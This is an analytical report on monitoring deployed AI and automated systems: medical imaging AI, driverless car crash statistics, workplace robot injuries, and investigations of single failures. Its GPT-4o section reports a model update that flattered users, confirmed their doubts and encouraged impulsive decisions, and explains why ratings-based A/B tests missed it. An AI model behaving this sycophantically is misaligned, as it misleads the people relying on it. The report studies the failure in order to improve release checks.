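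These discoveries are useful because, before 2024, the clinic often learned of missing results only when a radiologist complained. But in every case the program had stopped working or somebody was using it wrongly. None involved a program that ran normally and gave a wrong answer, which is the failure that matters most in a diagnosis. Mayo has some means of detecting such errors because specialists correct the outlines that several programs draw, and the clinic keeps the corrected versions for three programs. The corrections serve as labels and take little extra work, since the specialists would make them anyway.

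Cook and colleagues don't give the cost of the programme. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for hospitals deciding whether to adopt an AI tool, estimates that testing a model on local scans costs about 25 Canadian dollars per scan, 84% of which is for radiologists' time. At that price, the spot check described earlier, which needs about 380 cases to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, would cost nearly 10,000 dollars. If the disease appears on 1% of scans, detecting the same fall in the share of diseased patients the model identifies would take about 38,000 scans and cost nearly a million dollars.

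A hospital whose radiologists read every scan already has most of these labels in its reports, although radiologists who saw the AI's answer first may have followed it. Other hospitals have to pay for the labels. In KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked whether AI is viable if it raises the cost of care by 20%. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's own monitoring programme, which checks whether a system runs, how well it performs and what effect it has, and sets out specific actions to take when monitoring finds a problem.

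The European Society of Radiology recommends that hospitals collect data on AI devices after sale through dedicated staff and partly automatic systems, instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025, *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*). It also wants manufacturers to review the data about every 6 to 12 months and show hospitals the results. These recommendations are the opinions of 14 experts and haven't been tested in practice. But one reason not to depend on volunteers is that only 29% of respondents to the society's survey who use AI devices considered themselves familiar with the EU's rules on medical devices and their monitoring after sale.

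### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

If radiologists stop reading the X-rays, their reports no longer supply free labels for checking the AI. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers whether British hospitals could let AI report normal chest X-rays without a human reader. This could relieve a shortage, as Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. One Oxipit product already has European certification for this use. As of April 2026, however, autonomous reporting was illegal in Britain because radiation rules required a human to sign off each report.

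In the cited studies, programs set up to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If 400 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, a program that catches 99% of them wrongly clears four, and it correctly clears 168 to 402 of the 600 normal ones. Radiologists would have 17% to 41% fewer X-rays to read, and 1% to 2.3% of the cleared X-rays would be abnormal.

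At present a radiologist also reports on each X-ray, so hospitals can audit the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree. If the AI alone clears an X-ray, there is no second opinion, and a missed tumour may come to light only when the patient falls ill. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports would make up for the missing second opinion, because people report so few problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

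The sample of cleared X-rays to be re-read would have to be fairly large. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one in 1,000 shows a serious abnormality takes 3,000 re-readings that find none. A hospital network that clears 20,000 X-rays a year could do this and still avoid 85% of the readings, but a small hospital might need several years, and an update to the program could restart the count. The result also depends on the readers, who miss some abnormalities themselves.

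Readers will probably be more careful if they don't know which X-rays the AI has cleared, so the hospital should mix these into the ordinary workload. This would also help radiologists keep their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like, which Nash and colleagues say they may lose if they see only abnormal ones. Nash and colleagues also propose that trainees give second reports on cleared X-rays. This is good practice for the trainees, but a less experienced reader may overlook the same faint tumour as the program, which would make the program look safer than it is.

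Hospitals first need to agree on what "normal" means. Some studies count an X-ray as normal only if it shows nothing unusual, while others allow minor findings that don't matter. A program that calls an X-ray with an old lung scar normal could then be marked wrong in one hospital and right in another, much as Epic and Michigan disagreed about who had sepsis. A normal X-ray also doesn't always mean the patient is well. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, and a program that analyzes only the X-ray can't identify that need.

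If radiologists re-read 3,000 of the 20,000 X-rays the program cleared, they could estimate its error rate but would miss most of its errors, because no radiologist would check the other 17,000. Britain has no settled rule on whether the hospital or the manufacturer is responsible for a mistake. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work alone.

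## Field records of driverless vehicles and workplace robots

Driverless fleets produce better evidence about errors in use than medical AI does, because people usually notice a car crash at once, while a missed tumour can stay hidden for months. Waymo's fleet, the best documented, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although how many fewer depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for factory and warehouse robots from public records.

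### What a fleet record contains

A complete record would show how many miles the cars drove without a driver in each city and month, which software they ran, how often remote staff helped and how severe each crash was. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't cover miles, and Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by insurers.)

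Crash counts that are not adjusted for miles driven make a growing fleet look increasingly dangerous. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet there expanded, while the rate per mile fell.

Both sides of a comparison must also count the same thing. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares 1.67 driverless incidents per million miles with about 2.1 human crashes, but warns that the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the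 miles come only from California.

Waymo builds its human benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police records of crashed vehicles, and estimates of miles driven, from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
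4. It multiplies the resulting rate by its own miles, which gives the number of crashes to expect from human drivers over the same distance.

### Waymo's own comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts below are calculated from the differences the company published. The ranges are rough calculations that treat the human benchmark as exact.

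| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer | 77–85% fewer |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The reduction is largest for the types of crash that depend most on the car's own driving. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared to 169, probably because a careful car can still be hit from behind.

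Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report them separately and includes them in the first row. Its mileage is now close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes a fleet with no deaths. At the human rate that IIHS researchers found on similar roads, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If a fleet had two over that distance, its true rate could be from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it.

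### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided using Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Several reports often described the same crash, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, involved a person driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm striking a car.

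For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
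| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo hit a car from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Waymo was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The first two rows strongly support Waymo's claim. The row for cyclists is based on only three crashes, too few to support a conclusion. (Waymo's longer record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.) No Waymo crash in the period was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so this isn't evidence of a lower death rate.

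The method relies on judgement, though the researchers checked it against signs of police involvement. These signs appeared in 16% of the crashes they had marked as not reportable, 42% of those marked as possibly reportable and 68% of those marked as clearly reportable. The analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions.

Companies' descriptions of crashes can be misleading. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the reported points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way, even though it had been instructed to rely on the physical contact. About 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment were labelled "not reportable" because the description never mentioned the airbag.

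### Which human drivers?

Waymo and IIHS used very different human injury rates for San Francisco. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The second column is the IIHS figure divided by 0.68, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Human rate, IIHS | Human rate, IIHS, corrected | Human rate, Waymo | Waymo's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
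| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

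Waymo's choice is reasonable if those streets are as dangerous for everyone as its method estimates. With the corrected IIHS rates, Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 90% in San Francisco, and about 68% across the four cities. Both calculations support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes.

The weighting can't remove every difference between the routes. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the mileage data don't show the time of day, so Waymo can't adjust for it. None of its cities gets much snow, and its figures leave out freeways.

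The human average used to judge Waymo's crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is. It also cites a study done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

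### Empty cars, new software and remote help

A driverless car can travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Jang compared the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies with those of human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

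Waymo responds that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that caused an injury. This is good support for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

Software changes are harder to account for. Waymo combines all its versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to compare, and it notes that most of its miles are recent. Over 80% of them came after the period IIHS studied. But an average over many versions can hide a bad one. At Waymo's average rate, a new version would have about seven injury crashes in its first 10 million miles, and chance would remain a plausible explanation for a higher count until it reached 12. Waymo relies on its tests and safety case to approve each version before release.

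Remote staff also contribute to the record, usually by advising a car that is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed, without steering it themselves. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often this happens. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Half of Waymo's remote staff worked abroad and needed only a local driving licence. Their connections had an average delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. Tesla said its staff could drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

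Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The crash rates describe the whole service, including remote staff, so they are valid without knowing how often staff help. But they can't show how safe the software would be alone, or whether the rate would hold if each remote worker looked after more cars. The companies said their cars reject dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after following wrong information from a remote worker.

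### Fleets without published miles

Jang's method partly makes up for the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types instead. This comparison can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

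However, a fleet with a favourable mix of crash types can still crash often, because the mix would stay the same if crashes of every type doubled.

Researchers need to select crashes carefully because companies record the operator of a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise, which has since stopped operating, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other crash. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight.

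### California's disengagement counts

For years, the most widely quoted figure for other companies was the disengagement rate. A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes control because the technology has failed or something else worries them. California has required companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year since 2014. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*.

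The disengagement count depends on the driver's caution and the route's difficulty as well as the car's ability. A driver who takes over at every double-parked lorry records more disengagements than one who waits until the last moment, though waiting carries a greater risk of a crash. A company can improve its count by testing on quieter streets. The count also doesn't show which takeovers prevented a crash, because nobody knows what the car would have done next. Once a company removes the safety driver, it has no such takeovers to count.

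In April 2026 California adopted new rules that focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and require companies to report miles, according to Automotive Fleet. Reporting requirements depend on the company's permit, according to Inside Global Tech. It is easier to define when a car is immobilised than when a driver is worried. Counts of hard braking still need careful interpretation because they miss cases where a car fails to brake for a pedestrian.

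### Injuries from workplace robots

American employers must report a work-related death to the federal safety regulator, OSHA, within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. These rules apply whether or not a robot was involved, so researchers have to search the incident descriptions to find cases involving robots.

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. This count leaves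 out accidents in the many states that run their own safety programmes, and any accident whose description doesn't mention a robot.

Calculating a rate from either count would require robot-hours, preferably hours with people nearby, and employers don't have to report those. Industry figures on installed robots are a poor substitute because one robot may run three shifts a day while another stands idle. Employers don't have to report near misses to OSHA either. In the invented casting cell, the safety controller could log every time it stopped the arm because someone came close, but the log would stay with the company.

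The records also have no standard entry for whether a learned model controlled the robot. If an arm crushes a hand, the description may include an unexpected movement but not whether a fixed program, a faulty sensor or a model's output caused it. Nobody can therefore use these records to compare robots controlled by learned models with conventional ones.

### Robotic warehouses

Warehouse records come closer to providing an injury rate, because many employers report both injuries and hours worked. The standard rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly the yearly hours of 100 full-time workers.

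In 2020 the news organisation Reveal obtained internal Amazon records and reported that from 2016 to 2019, serious injuries were more than 50% more frequent at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses. Amazon disputed Reveal's account of its safety record. It later said that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that led to lost working time.

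Both results may be correct, since they cover different years. Heavier items also go more often to warehouses without robots, which makes the robotic ones look safer. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more of the less severe ones. A plausible explanation is that robots spare workers long walks and some heavy work but leave them repeating the same movements faster.

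If so, most of the extra injuries come from the pace of work rather than collisions. A robot can meet every speed and distance limit and still bring shelves to a worker at a pace that strains the worker's shoulders.

### Humanoids at work

Most public information about humanoid robots in factories comes from their makers' announcements. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. It said the forearm failed most often. One of Figure's targets was zero human interventions per shift, but it didn't publish the actual number. The same month, Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia.

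These figures show that the robots did useful work for months. They don't include injuries, falls or near misses, or the hours people spent within the robots' reach. Even if nobody was hurt in Figure's 1,250 hours, the injury rate could be as high as one in every 417 hours under the rule of three. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without an injury, or 34 years of continuous work by one robot.

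Figure's former head of product safety sued the company that month, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Public injury records could not settle whether the robots are that strong, because a robot may be able to break a skull without ever having hit anyone. Measuring the force of its movements would test this more directly.

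## Investigations of single failures

Crash rates and injury counts measure how often systems fail, but they rarely show why the checks missed a particular failure. An investigator who can question staff and reconstruct the order of events has a better chance of finding out. The four well-documented cases below involve two driverless fleets, a chatbot and a factory robot. In each, somebody had a warning sign or the relevant facts before anyone acted on them.

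### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a driverless car and fled. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then, by Cruise's account, the software classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

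Pulling over after a scraped door is sensible because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data and found that the woman's legs stayed in view of one of the car's cameras. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them as part of a person. The car therefore had no working check for whether someone was underneath it, although the camera provided the necessary images.

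Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change this behaviour. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so mileage alone would probably not have revealed the fault. Engineers could have staged such a crash with a dummy, but they would first have had to think of the scenario.

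Cruise's staff saw in the car's video within hours that it had dragged a pedestrian, and more than 100 employees knew before the company met officials the next day. Cruise tried to show regulators the full 45-second video, but they received only part of it because of "internet connectivity issues", according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

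Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's handling of an accident. The firm interviewed 88 people and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found no intentional deception, as SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports. But Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that both companies were the firm's clients, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

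Quinn Emanuel could establish who knew what and when because it had access to internal messages, but later events also cast doubt on its conclusion about intent. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

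### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to load or unload children. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved.

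Waymo's monitoring detected that one of its cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus on 22 September. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. By then a video of a pass in Atlanta had reached the news, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident from the media and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA's standing order covers crashes, so it doesn't require a company to report an illegal pass without a collision. The agency still thought earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

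The Atlanta video also prompted the Austin school district to check its own recordings. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, but the recordings showed Waymo cars passing buses since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The camera system was meant for fining human drivers, but its recordings also let people outside Waymo identify the cars' mistakes.

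Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and had installed it on every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first pass the company linked to the fault. It filed a formal recall in December.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses. Five of these passes came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates. In one, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars while buses carry students, and Waymo refused because it disagreed about the risk. Some of the five passes may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the fix, so the passes alone don't show that the fix failed.

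The passes continued, though, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, five more than about eight weeks earlier. Excluding roughly three weeks of school holidays, the new rate was about one per school week, down from an average of 1.5, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. In early December Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses, and two or three of the new passes happened after that.

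One of the later passes, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had correctly stopped the car and requested a check, but the worker's answer was wrong. Correcting the software's judgement about blocking buses would not have prevented this pass.

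The recall may not explain all the earlier passes either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. But the district's recordings begin in August, before the new software was in wide use.

NHTSA is now examining whether the fix was adequate. In November 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles and said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). However, the period since the fix is about four times as long as the period between the August release and the fix. Comparing the two requires knowing how often the cars met stopped buses, which NHTSA asked Waymo to report in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency is keeping the total count of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo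 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers has the same problem. Drivers in Austin illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Waymo's 24 passes are a tiny share of that, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. That month the NTSB added another illegal pass, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB has yet to publish a probable cause, and NHTSA's query is a set of questions, not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo's recall report mentions no collisions from the fault, so a fleet with a low injury-crash rate could have this problem without it showing up in the crash figures.

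### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the model before release. OpenAI ran it on stored test questions and on safety tests, which focused mostly on malicious users. Staff experts also talked to it. A small number of ordinary users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given different versions.

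The stored tests generally looked good, and users liked the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the version because it gave the favourable figures more weight than the unease of a few experts.

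The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so training that made the model more agreeable could also raise its test score. A trial with more users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

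By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI says it learned this from monitoring early use and from internal signals. Users were also posting examples of the model's absurd praise online. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this before it understood the cause because it still had a version that worked better.

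OpenAI gave a tentative explanation within a week. It thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to weaken the training signal that had limited sycophancy. It published no test scores and no estimate of how many people got harmful advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare effect could have reached many people.

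OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release. Testers' judgement can be enough, even if the A/B test looks good.
- The release checks include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight, and some updates go first to volunteers who give direct feedback.
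- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

A sycophancy test should help catch the same fault next time, but it won't detect a fault that nobody has listed. Letting testers block a release covers more kinds of failure, but it depends on managers deferring to vague objections when the figures are good, which they failed to do in April.

### A factory robot in Alabama

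On 18 June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered a robot's enclosure with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. OSHA announced its findings that December.

A procedure called lockout should have protected her. Before anyone enters a machine, workers shut off its power, and each person puts their own padlock on the switch and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the machine until the last person has come out. OSHA found that Ajin let workers enter without doing this and had failed to provide safety locks. It proposed about $2.5 million in penalties for Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout rule and causing her death.

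A robot that is waiting for a signal looks much like one that is switched off. If clearing a fault supplies that signal, the repair can start the arm. OSHA's findings didn't involve a learned model, but lockout would protect people just as well from a learned controller that did something unexpected, because it works regardless of what makes the robot move.

Lockout, which means padlocking a machine's power off before anyone enters it, works only if workers use it. An inspector can check whether a factory has enough padlocks and written instructions, but that doesn't show what workers do when the line has stopped and a supervisor wants it running. A record of 300 entries without an injury is weak reassurance, because by the rule of three it is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an injury risk of up to about 1% per entry.

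### Who noticed and who acted

The table compares the earliest known sign of each problem with the first effective response.

| Case | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Staff found the dragging on video within hours | California suspended the driverless permits after 22 days |
| Waymo | Company monitoring picked up a pass from 22 September | Waymo completed a software fix after eight weeks, but passes continued |
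| GPT-4o | Expert testers felt uneasy before release | OpenAI restored the old version within about five days of starting the release |
| Ajin | Workers entered without locking off the power | None before the accident |

Some of these failures involved things the checks didn't measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Cruise's software didn't determine whether a person was under the car. NHTSA collected crash reports, but Waymo's cars were breaking the law without crashing. More data of the same kind would have helped little in these cases.

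In other respects, people had the information but didn't act on it or didn't do enough. OpenAI heard its testers' doubts and released the model anyway. Cruise's employees knew about the dragging while regulators were still working from an incomplete account. At Ajin, anyone watching the workers go in could have seen that they had no locks. Waymo partly fits this pattern, because it measured the passes, found a cause and changed the software, but kept its cars running near school buses before it had good evidence that the change was enough.

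The Austin school district had the best recordings of Waymo's passes but couldn't make the company stop. California's regulator could take Cruise's cars off the road, but it needed facts that Cruise had. An outside observer with both independent evidence and the power to halt a system would have been in a stronger position than either.

### Failures that nobody publishes

These cases became public because two people were severely injured, the school buses carried someone else's cameras, and millions of people could try the flattering chatbot themselves. When a company's monitor catches a fault early and staff repair it the same afternoon, there is rarely a public report. Published cases therefore can't show what share of failures monitoring catches, and they probably make monitoring look worse than it is. They also leave out failures that nobody has noticed, which would make monitoring look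 better. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a similar limit.

Hindsight also makes early signs of a failure seem clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers were right to feel uneasy about this update, but OpenAI hasn't published how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose 5 updates in 100 are bad, and the testers object to all 5 and to a fifth of the 95 good ones. Then 19 of their 24 objections would be false alarms. OpenAI might still be right to delay all 24 updates if a delay does much less harm than a bad release. To decide that, it needs a record of every objection, including objections to updates that turned out fine.
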